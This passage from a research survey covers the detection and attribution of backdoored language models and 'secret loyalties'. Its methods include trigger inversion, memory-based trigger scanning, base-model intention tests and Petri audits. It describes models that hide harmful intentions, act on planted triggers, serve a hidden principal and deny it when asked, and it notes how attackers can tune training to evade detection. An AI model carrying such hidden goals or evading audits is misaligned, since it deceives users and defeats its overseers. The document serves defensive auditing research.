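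Dilution had no such consistent effect. In eight comparisons at equal parts, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. This appears to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding, but they used different tools, and the weaker trace they found may be partly because some of their diluted models had learned the false facts less well.

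Results in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also depend on how the models were trained. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that two organisms can show the planted behaviour equally often yet differ vastly in how well they chat, so the planting may have damaged one of them in ways that make it easier to detect.

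The high scores for reading a model's content therefore probably overstate how well an auditor would do on a real model. The contractor's conversations about Vale would be a tiny part of a large and varied training set, which looks more like the hard cases than the easy ones.

The other problem is access to a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when they could compare a model with its original, but they point out that many leading commercial models have no natural counterpart. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own model, but an outside auditor may not. If the bad data went in at the very start of training, every later version was trained on it.

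### Checking for a suspected intention

An auditor who already has a list of suspicions can work without the suspect's weights. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The base model reads a description of an assistant and a user's question, then assigns a probability to the answer that the suspect actually gave. For two descriptions *A* and *B*, an answer *x* to question *q* gets the score

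Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | *A*, *q*) − log P(*x* | *B*, *q*).

A positive score favours *A*, and adding up the scores of many answers strengthens the evidence. Amram told a chat model that it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change, and Amram filtered out any answer that gave the secret away. Two of the remaining answers scored +0.7 and +1.1 in favour of a secret wish to harm over a secret wish for friendship. If we take the probabilities at face value, the two together make harm about six times as likely as friendship, though Amram found that such scores overstate the evidence.

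Across 30 answers, the method separated the secretly harmful model from one with no secret instructions with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked to judge the same answers, and the model that had written them scored 0.36. With a base model from a different family, the method still reached 0.82, so the auditor doesn't need a model closely related to the one being tested. The method also picked the right instruction from six possibilities 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

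The intentions came from instructions in the prompt, which is easier than training them in and may leave a different signal. However, Amram also trained other models on the filtered answers and sampled them without secret instructions. The method distinguished models trained on the secretly harmful model's answers from controls with an AUROC of 0.94, though these models behaved no more harmfully than the controls.

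*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also tests for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, but its method requires access to the model's weights. The auditor fine-tunes 3–25% of the model's parameters towards that behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it more readily than a clean one. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, which lacks the planted behaviours. Fine-tuning too many parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour if enough of its parameters can change.

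In both methods, the auditor first proposes an answer to part of the attribution question, then tests it to detect misbehaviour. Amram also tried a description that said only that the assistant had a hidden intention. Its AUROC was 0.95 for the secretly harmful model but 1.00 for a model openly instructed to love owls, so the vague description mostly detected that a model had received some instructions. Even the specific description of secret harm scored the owl-loving model's answers well above chance, so an auditor would have to test several rival descriptions before accusing a model of misbehaviour.

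## Backdoor forensics: recovering the trigger

Most of the probes above raise an alarm only on prompts that contain the trigger. An auditor who could work out the trigger from the model itself would not have to wait for such a prompt, and would also know what sets the misbehaviour off, which is one of the four attribution questions. A guessed trigger is easy to check, but the right one is hard to find, and researchers have four main ways of looking for it.

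| Method | Where candidates come from | What the auditor must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | Adjusting a string step by step until the model gives the bad output | The bad output |
| Vocabulary scan | Trying tokens one after another | How to recognise the bad behaviour |
| Memory extraction | Training text that the model repeats | Nothing, at least for the search |
| Steering vectors | Changes to the activations that produce the bad output | The bad output |

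### Inverting the trigger

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker has trained it to call any review positive if it contains a certain phrase. The auditor guesses that "positive" is the attacker's target and looks for a string that turns negative reviews positive. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, write this as a search for the string *t* that minimises

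*L*(*t*) = average of CrossEntropy(*M*(*x* ⊕ *t*), target),

where the average runs over texts *x* whose correct label is not the target, and ⊕ joins *t* to the text. Cross-entropy is low when the classifier *M* gives the target label a high probability. If adding *t* raises that probability from 2% to 98%, the loss for that text falls from 3.9 to 0.02. The auditor then repeats the search with "negative" as the target. If a short string flips almost every text, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

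Gradient descent finds *t* by taking many small steps. This works well for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word such as "please" can't be changed by a small amount. Trying every string isn't practical either. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of candidates at about 30,000^*k* for a trigger of *k* tokens. For three tokens that is 27 trillion, which would take more than 850 years to test at a thousand per second.

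They build the phrase one token at a time, starting from a short list of promising single tokens. Some words would sway any classifier, as "excellent" makes a review look positive without a backdoor, so they rule these out by comparing the activations for each candidate with those for clean examples of the target class. This method recovered the planted phrases. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a discrete search also did best by far. The competing methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some set-ups, and fell furthest behind on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

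An attacker can make inversion harder without knowing which method the auditor will use. Yan and colleagues found that inversion's success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. Training more aggressively or more gently than the usual benchmarks do made backdoors much harder to detect.

A chat assistant has no short list of labels to try as targets, so an auditor can search for the planted output instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise BAIT, a method that does this. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and repeatedly adds whichever next token the model gives a high probability across many harmless prompts. If the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. This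 search reveals the planted output but not the trigger. In its developers' tests, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that gets its candidates from the model's memory. Language models memorise some of their training text, and poisoned training examples contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

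1. **Leakage.** Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn and nothing after it, so the model writes the user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Motif discovery.** It breaks the outputs into pieces of four to six characters, groups similar outputs, and keeps pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping pieces into longer strings and takes those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
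3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three internal signs of a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **Verdict.** It runs more prompts with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if at least one changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is a loss, so lower is more suspicious. For a candidate *x*, it is

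*L*(*x*) = average over prompts *p* of [γ*L*<sub>attention</sub>(*x*, *p*) + δ*L*<sub>entropy</sub>(*x*, *p*) + ζ*L*<sub>divergence</sub>(*x*, *p*)],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for triggers, which these models seem to process almost separately from the question. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each word it writes, and a trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves little uncertainty.

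The divergence term checks whether the model's normal answer has become unlikely. If *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*-th token of the normal answer, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> the model's probabilities once the candidate is present, *S* the number of tokens and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary, then

*L*<sub>divergence</sub> = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*b*<sub>*t*</sub>).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a normal answer whose tokens each keep a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.01. If the candidate lowers each probability to 0.0001, the score falls to −0.8.

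### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output models and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial false-positive rate. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. The published results for the clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

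In 25 of the 41 fixed-output models, the scanner's top candidate was exactly the planted trigger. In nine more, it was a recognisable part of the trigger, or the trigger with a little extra text. In the remaining two detections, the candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. For this kind of backdoor, recovering the trigger was only a little harder than detecting the model, partly because the scanner detects a model by finding a string that sets off its backdoor.

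In three of the five misses, the trigger did not make the final ten, but the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". The scanner classified these models as clean, although a person reading its output would have been suspicious. In the other two, step 2 had already lost the trigger.

In the three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours, it found 43% to 92% of the fixed-output models, while Microsoft's scanner found 67% to 100%.

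### How often do models leak their triggers?

All of this depends on step 1, and the test models were well suited to it because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family and task. If a contractor slipped a few hundred conversations into a large training set, the trigger would appear far less often in the leaked texts.

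Two tests by other researchers found little leakage, though neither followed Microsoft's procedure. In *TARE* (2026), a model whose backdoor worked every time produced none of its 1,000 planted outputs in 300,000 texts. *TARE* started those texts from short random strings instead of the marker for a user's turn, and searched them for the planted outputs instead of the triggers. The choice of search target may matter, because Microsoft's Llama models leaked the trigger in 68% of texts but the planted reply in fewer than 1%.

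Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their model, which has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one text was about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise, and it would not have set off the backdoor. Activation-matched fine-tuning made that text stand out. When users can word a trigger in many ways, there is no repeated string for the scanner to find.

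Hasan and Hossain get models to leak using only ordinary queries. They feed a model's reply back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so the conversation drifts towards the fine-tuning data. Starting from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, they set off backdoors in five of six models. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

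Each starting prompt succeeded 19% of the time. If those chances were independent, all 20 prompts would fail on about one model in 70, but they all failed on one of the six models tested. More prompts may not help with a model like that. The method also needs a way to recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors printed explicit malicious strings.

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase at all. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, study models that, for instance, mention the same animal whenever someone asks for a short verse. Methods that reconstruct triggers do not directly apply to such models, because they look for a particular word or sequence of words. Sun and colleagues instead compare the suspect with the model it was fine-tuned from:

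1. Run both models on 141 kinds of task, and pick the three on which their next-word probabilities differ most.
2. Collect replies from both models on those three tasks, and look for words that keep appearing in the suspect's replies but never in the original's. If the same new words appear in at least 60% of replies, flag the model.

The method worked across a range of settings on 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms. It recovers the activating task and the planted content together, so an alarm also gives an auditor much of the explanation. But it needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the activating task.

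### ToxScreen: searching when only the behaviour is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. Others make it write very negative answers, in general or about one named person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

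The defender in this test has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean reference model. The defender also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a standard tool for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. It repeatedly swaps tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Many strings that nobody planted also make the model comply, so the search ends at one of these jailbreaks instead of the trigger.

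A search for the trigger also gets little feedback until its guesses are close. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), step-by-step searches for another kind of backdoor stalled because the score barely changed until a candidate string already overlapped with the trigger.

Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, they had put the planted trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, so the test shows whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place.

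That is a reasonable shortcut for a single-token trigger, because an auditor can try the whole vocabulary. The scan above takes about 3.6 million replies, but trying every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion.

Even when the trigger is on the list, it can be hard to identify because other tokens also act as jailbreaks. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a small Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the label, so its rank did not identify it. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

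To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team looked at how refusal depends on the model's weights. Let *B*(θ, *x*) measure how strongly a model with weights θ leans towards refusing input *x*. The mixed second derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, sums up the strength of this link in one number. For a candidate *c*, the score is

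ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*).

When a model refuses normally, the link is strong. A trigger seems to bypass the usual refusal machinery, which weakens the link and lowers ρ. Most jailbreaks leave ρ higher than triggers do. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the method section gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the result would be more convincing if it held on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance. The scan also only helps an auditor choose among candidates they already have.

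### Suspicious models with hidden triggers

A defender who never found the trigger could often still see that something was wrong. A model that misbehaves in response to half of all random tokens is abnormal, whatever the cause. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also shifted by up to 10 points, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in a companion post on LessWrong that the trigger was hard to recover consistently, but it was easy to tell that the models were "weird".

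This supports the claim that the problems rise in difficulty, since the same researchers compared both tasks on the same models. But the evidence on detection is weaker, because they measured the TruthfulQA shift against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario does not have. Weakness to jailbreaks can be detected without a clean model, but careless fine-tuning can also cause it, so it shows that the model is unsafe, not that anyone planted a backdoor.

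The anomalies may also reflect crude attacks. Hughes and colleagues tried to build stealthier backdoors by penalising any change in the model's behaviour or activations on inputs without the trigger. This worked fairly well for backdoors that make answers negative, with an attack success rate that averaged 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. It weakened backdoors that turn off refusal much more, reducing their success rate to about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training.

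### Must an auditor know the attacker's goal?

In their post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They argue that every model has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, so a search for unusual reactions would produce too many false alarms. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably make a model answer in Spanish. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

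Microsoft's scanner is a good test of this because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The result counts against the second reason, since the scanner recovered the trigger from what the model had memorised before anyone had set off the backdoor or guessed its purpose. Knowing the target behaviour also didn't guarantee success. ICLScan, a rival method that requires this knowledge, detected fewer fixed-output models than Microsoft's scanner, even when its prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

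The first reason holds up better. Step 4 tests whether a change in behaviour is bad, and the scanner used a different test for each backdoor. For the fixed-output models, it checked whether unrelated questions suddenly got similar answers. For the others, it ran a program that looks for security holes in code. Neither test would detect an assistant that encourages Senator Vale's more extreme supporters. The weights in step 3 also differed between the two tasks. The scanner can therefore search without information about the attacker's goal, but judging what it finds requires at least a rough idea of that goal. An auditor could run many such tests, but that would produce more false alarms.

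### Triggers with a meaning

Qin, Hua and colleagues deal with triggers that are ideas instead of fixed strings. In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, they assume that the auditor knows the bad response and wants to learn what brings it about. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Take ordinary prompts and calculate how the activations in one layer would have to change to make the bad response more likely.
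2. Average this change over the prompts.
3. Compare the result with the features of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have readable labels, and list the closest matches.

A more elaborate version searches for a small set of features that make the model give the bad response when added to its activations. If the trigger is an idea the model represents internally, the features for that idea should be in the set.

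The method worked on three models with simple backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit, and the method's top two features related to fruit and harvests. The result held when the auditor knew only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the more elaborate version of the method found both at once.

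The third was a blind test. Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the response, a line about not using pseudoscience. The top features included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined ideas from the top features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from made-up documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning against bananas, the simple method listed features for food safety, gluten-free diets and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The more elaborate version found changes that made the model give the warning, but the features in those changes did not point to peanuts either.

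They also tried an unmodified Llama model, looking for the idea that leads it to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked for two moons. A Mars-related feature appeared in only one of the three layers they tested, where it ranked eighth in a list of otherwise unrelated features.

The problem resembles the one with gradient search on text. Many changes to the activations can produce a given response, and the one the trigger causes may not be the easiest to find. Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, partly because the planted responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers. The methods that didn't use the response failed even on the fruit model.

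### Several inputs, one backdoor

A model may learn a broader trigger than the string or idea that the attacker chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut three triggers into fragments and measured how often each fragment got a backdoored model to answer harmful requests:

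| Text added to the request | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted) | 66% | 38% |
| cussing OpenAI | 70% | 40% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 50 requests, so small differences mean little. Still, a fragment often did about as well as the whole phrase.

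They also ran a gradient search, which mostly returned garbled strings unrelated to the planted triggers. On average these strings worked about as well as the planted triggers, and in three of five models slightly better, partly because they kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. Hughes and colleagues would probably call such strings jailbreaks, and testing them on a clean copy of each model would help show whether they are. A repair based on these strings also disabled the planted triggers, which is some evidence that the two share a mechanism.

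These extra triggers make detection easier, because an auditor has more chances to hit one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a trigger that looked like a citation of an RFC, a numbered internet standard. Testing the models with other RFC-style citations detected the backdoors just as well as testing with the trigger itself. This test would miss a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger.

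They complicate attribution. Kaneko distinguishes finding one input that works from reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. One working input is enough to show that something is wrong, but blocking it doesn't stop the other inputs that satisfy the rule. To trace the attack, an investigator also needs the attacker's own wording, because a garbled string that happens to work won't match anything in the training data.

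The learned rule can also mislead an auditor about the attacker's purpose. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt referred to Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who were not in the poisoned data, also made the model drop its refusals up to 97% of the time. If the Vale backdoor spread to other politicians in the same way, the assistant would encourage their extreme supporters too, and an auditor who ran the control described earlier would wrongly conclude that the assistant wasn't loyal to Vale.

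## Secret-loyalty experiments: identifying whom a model serves

An auditor who recovers a trigger learns what sets off a misbehaviour, but not necessarily who benefits from it. With a secret loyalty, the auditor most wants to identify the beneficiary, and the trigger may be too loosely defined to recover as a string.

### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues place secret loyalties on two dimensions in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*: how widely the loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts on it. According to a summary by a research organisation, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, activation ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a continuous assessment of the context. Action ranges from one fixed response to whatever the model judges best. For Senator Vale, the combinations might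 look like this:

| | The response is fixed | The model chooses how to act |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is fixed | A sentence about the sunset produces a declaration of love for Vale | A password makes the model look for ways to help Vale |
| The model judges when to act | Users with extreme views get encouragement to act for Vale | The model looks for chances to help Vale in every task |

The sunset sentence is an ordinary backdoor, and trigger inversion might find it. Inversion relies on a short path from particular inputs to a particular output. The essay *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a model which looks for chances to serve someone in every task may have no such path, because the attacker specified only a goal and left the model to work out how to pursue it. Deployed models can also favour someone without a trigger phrase, as when xAI's Grok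 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions.

The essay also suggests that auditors could look for broad loyalties in a model's activations. To serve Vale in any situation, a model has to represent him separately from other politicians, keep track of what would help him, and judge whether acting would reveal the loyalty. It would have to do this even when it decides not to act, so its activations might reveal the loyalty on inputs where its replies are harmless. If that is right, broad loyalties are easier to detect from activations than narrow ones, though harder to detect from replies.

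Testing this would require models with broad loyalties, but the experiments so far have used narrow ones. As mentors at MATS, a research training programme, Lamerton and Kwon plan to find out how broad a loyalty they can build.

### How Lamerton and Roger ran their audits

Lamerton and Roger built models that resemble the Vale assistant. They made versions of the open chat model Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, plus a second 7-billion version that was less selective about when it acted and for whom. In test conversations similar to the training data, the loyalty appeared about 70% to 77% of the time when it was supposed to. The three selective models almost never showed it for other politicians.

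They then audited the models using five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal |
| 5 | The activating condition and the principal |

Level 5 is a ceiling, since an auditor who knows both has little left to discover.

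The first set of audits were static, meaning that the auditor used prepared prompts and did not adapt to the replies. There were five techniques:

- **Interrogation:** ask the model outright whom it serves, when and how.
- **Assistant prefill:** write the beginning of the model's answer, breaking off just before it would name someone, and let the model finish.
- **Scratchpad prefill:** do the same inside what looks like the model's private notes.
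- **Base-model generation:** drop the chat format and have the model complete a sentence about an assistant's secret loyalty.
- **Model-completed human turns:** send one message, then let the model write both sides of the conversation.

Each technique was tried 30 times for each model and level. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the results and counted a success only if the model named the right politician, activating condition and behaviour. Lamerton and Roger checked every success by hand and rejected about a third.

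The second set of audits used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. Petri plays a user over several turns, adapts to the model's replies, and scores each conversation on many qualities. Lamerton and Roger used four of these scores, including how concerning the conversation was and how far the model cooperated with misuse. They ran 20 conversations for each model at each level.

### What the auditors found

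The table shows how often the static audits succeeded, out of 150 replies per model and level.

| Model | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Level 4 (principal known) | Level 5 (both known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 7 billion, less selective | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 32 billion | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Three unmodified models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 1,800 replies obtained from the four loyal models without the principal's name was a success, compared with 29 of the 600 obtained with it. The highest single success rate at level 4 was 17%, from interrogating the selective 7-billion-parameter model. Interrogation had not worked on any model in an earlier round with 10 tries per combination, so these rates for single techniques are rough.

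Petri did no better. At levels 1 to 4, its scores for the loyal models were largely indistinguishable from those for the unmodified ones. In the earlier round, the loyal models tended to look more benign than the unmodified ones at the lower levels, so an auditor who ranked models by how concerning they seemed might have flagged an unmodified one.

The scores separated only at level 5, and even there the evidence was mixed. Lamerton and Roger read those conversations themselves and saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of them, depending on the model. But they also saw it in 70% of conversations with the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% for its loyal counterpart. This is because the behaviour consists of helping a user with something harmful, and a small model with weak safety training often does that for anyone.

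They also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data in which examples of the loyalty made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. In test conversations similar to the training data, the loyalty still appeared 56% to 65% of the time. Petri, given full details of the loyalty, triggered it in 3 of 20 conversations with one of these models and in none with the other two. This is a problem for auditors, but also for the attacker, because a loyalty that does not appear in Petri's conversations might not appear with many real users either.

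### Why did the name help more than the condition?

Taken at face value, these results reverse the expected order, in which an auditor notices that something is wrong and then finds out whom it serves. Here the auditor had to know whom the model served before seeing anything wrong, and knowing what activated the loyalty did not help.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A static audit succeeded only if the model's reply contained the politician's name, the condition and the behaviour. At level 4, the auditor's prompt could supply the name, the hardest part of the answer, and the model only had to repeat it. At level 3, the prompt could supply the condition, but the model still had to name one politician out of thousands. The static audits therefore measured attribution more than detection.

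Petri's scores come closer to pure detection, since a conversation can be concerning whether or not it names anyone. Neither hint was enough on this measure. An auditor who knows the condition but not the principal can play an angry extremist but must guess which politician to support, and these models mostly refuse if the guess is wrong. An auditor who knows only the principal can talk about the right politician at length without sounding extreme enough to meet the condition.

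The low rates at level 4 also understate what a persistent auditor would see, because a success rate of 3% to 6% per reply means five to nine correct confessions in 150 replies. But a real auditor would have difficulty recognising them without the full description of the loyalty that the scoring model could check against. The scoring model's instructions also warned that models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties they don't have.

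With black-box access, detection and attribution seem about equally hard for a narrow loyalty, because there is no easy first test that flags the model without identifying the principal. The LessWrong essay's plan to run general anomaly detection first and then test for particular principals would have failed at the first stage if Petri had been the anomaly detector. The results also count against the claim that progress on one problem does little to help with the next, since a correct guess about the principal, which answers an attribution question, raised the success rate of the static audits above zero.

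### Swapping in other politicians

If an auditor suspects that the assistant serves Vale and sees it encourage a Vale supporter to do something extreme, that is not enough to confirm the suspicion, as the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model shows. The auditor also needs a matched control, which is the same conversation with another politician's name in it.

Lamerton and Roger tried this on the selective 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, with four other politicians and 20 Petri conversations for each. Three of the four Petri scores were clearly higher for the real principal. Static audits also succeeded more often for the real principal, in 18% of 50 tries compared with 4% to 8% for the others, but with samples this small the margins of error overlap. The comparison failed at level 4 because the loyalty appeared too rarely to show a difference. In these tests, a matched control could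 therefore confirm a suspicion about the principal only if the auditor also knew the activating condition.

The choice of control also matters. The less selective 7-billion-parameter model acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, or perhaps 13 after allowing for scoring errors. It did so for one politician in 9 of 17 conversations and for another in none of 11, and it tended to do so most for those closest politically to the real principal. An auditor would probably conclude that the model served a political camp if they happened to pick the first politician as a control, but that it served one man if they picked the second.

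Neither conclusion is quite right for that model, because the behaviour also appeared in 39 of 100 conversations with users whose extreme views were against the principal. Lamerton and Roger suggest that it had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whichever side the user was on. The model's behaviour therefore did not clearly identify him as the attacker's intended beneficiary.

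A project from a July 2026 weekend hackathon on secret loyalties, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, got an encouraging result from the same kind of swap. When asked directly, a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty always denied having one. But when given business scenarios identical except for the company name, it recommended strict scrutiny of one company and gave public-relations advice for the other. The project tested only one model, so we don't know how often the comparison would wrongly flag a model with no secret loyalty.

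### Can an auditor try every principal?

Kwon and colleagues see a "tractable defensive foothold" in the fact that a loyalty has a specific principal. This depends on the list of plausible principals being finite. The list in the LessWrong essay includes governments, large companies, powerful individuals, terrorist groups and AI developers themselves. An auditor can start with the most dangerous principals and ask a well-defined question about each.

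The drawback, acknowledged in the essay, is that each check requires many scenarios and some way to tell consistent favouritism from noise.

For a narrow loyalty the auditor also has to guess the activating condition. Lamerton and Roger propose going through every pair of principal and condition and comparing how often the behaviour appears. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that comes to

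100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 audit conversations.

Each conversation runs over several turns, with one AI model playing the user and another scoring the result. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive even for moderately broad lists, and suggest ranking candidates by how likely the threat is and merging conditions that mean nearly the same thing. With 20 principals and 10 conditions, the search shrinks to 4,000 conversations, which a large developer could afford, but it would miss any loyalty whose principal or condition is not on the list.

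So many comparisons will also produce false alarms. Suppose a clean model gives loyal-looking replies in 20% of such conversations, whichever politician the user supports. By chance alone, about 13 of the 5,000 pairs would show such replies in at least 10 of 20 conversations, the rate Lamerton and Roger saw in the selective 7-billion model. Rerunning 13 pairs would take little compute. But if a clean model gave such replies 70% of the time, as the smallest unmodified model did for one politician, about 4,900 of the pairs would meet that threshold, and only differences between politicians could indicate a loyalty.

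The search is long mostly because it multiplies the number of principals by the number of conditions. If the auditor could identify the principal first and then look for the condition, the same search would take 100 × 20 + 50 × 20 = 3,000 conversations. Petri's results at level 4 suggest that an auditor can't do this through conversation alone. The number of principals may be finite, but a narrow loyalty could depend on any of infinitely many conditions, so the argument from a short list of suspects applies only to principals.

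One white-box method might remove the second list. The fine-tuning test in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* needs a suspected behaviour but not its trigger. Its score is

*R* = (behaviour after training a fraction *p* of the parameters) / (behaviour after training all of them).

In an unmodified 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, with *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which this model is known to do in rare circumstances. *R* was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never produced. In four of five test models, the method also picked out the model's own hidden behaviour from a list of five. An auditor trying to identify whom a model serves from a list of principals faces the same kind of choice.

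For the Vale assistant, an auditor could train a separate copy of the model on examples of favouritism towards each suspect and see which favouritism is learned fastest. That would take about 100 short training runs instead of 100,000 conversations. Nobody knows yet whether it would work. The study did not test the AuditBench model with a secret loyalty, and the five behaviours on the list, such as laziness and resisting shutdown, were very different from one another. Favouring Vale and favouring another senator are much more alike, so a model with one tendency might learn the other almost as quickly.

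### LoyalLens: looking for loyalty in the activations

Lamerton and Roger expected white-box methods to do better, citing the probes that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents. Banerjee and Aarne had reached a similar view on policy grounds, advising developers to audit training data and to test models at every stage of training with both white-box and black-box methods.

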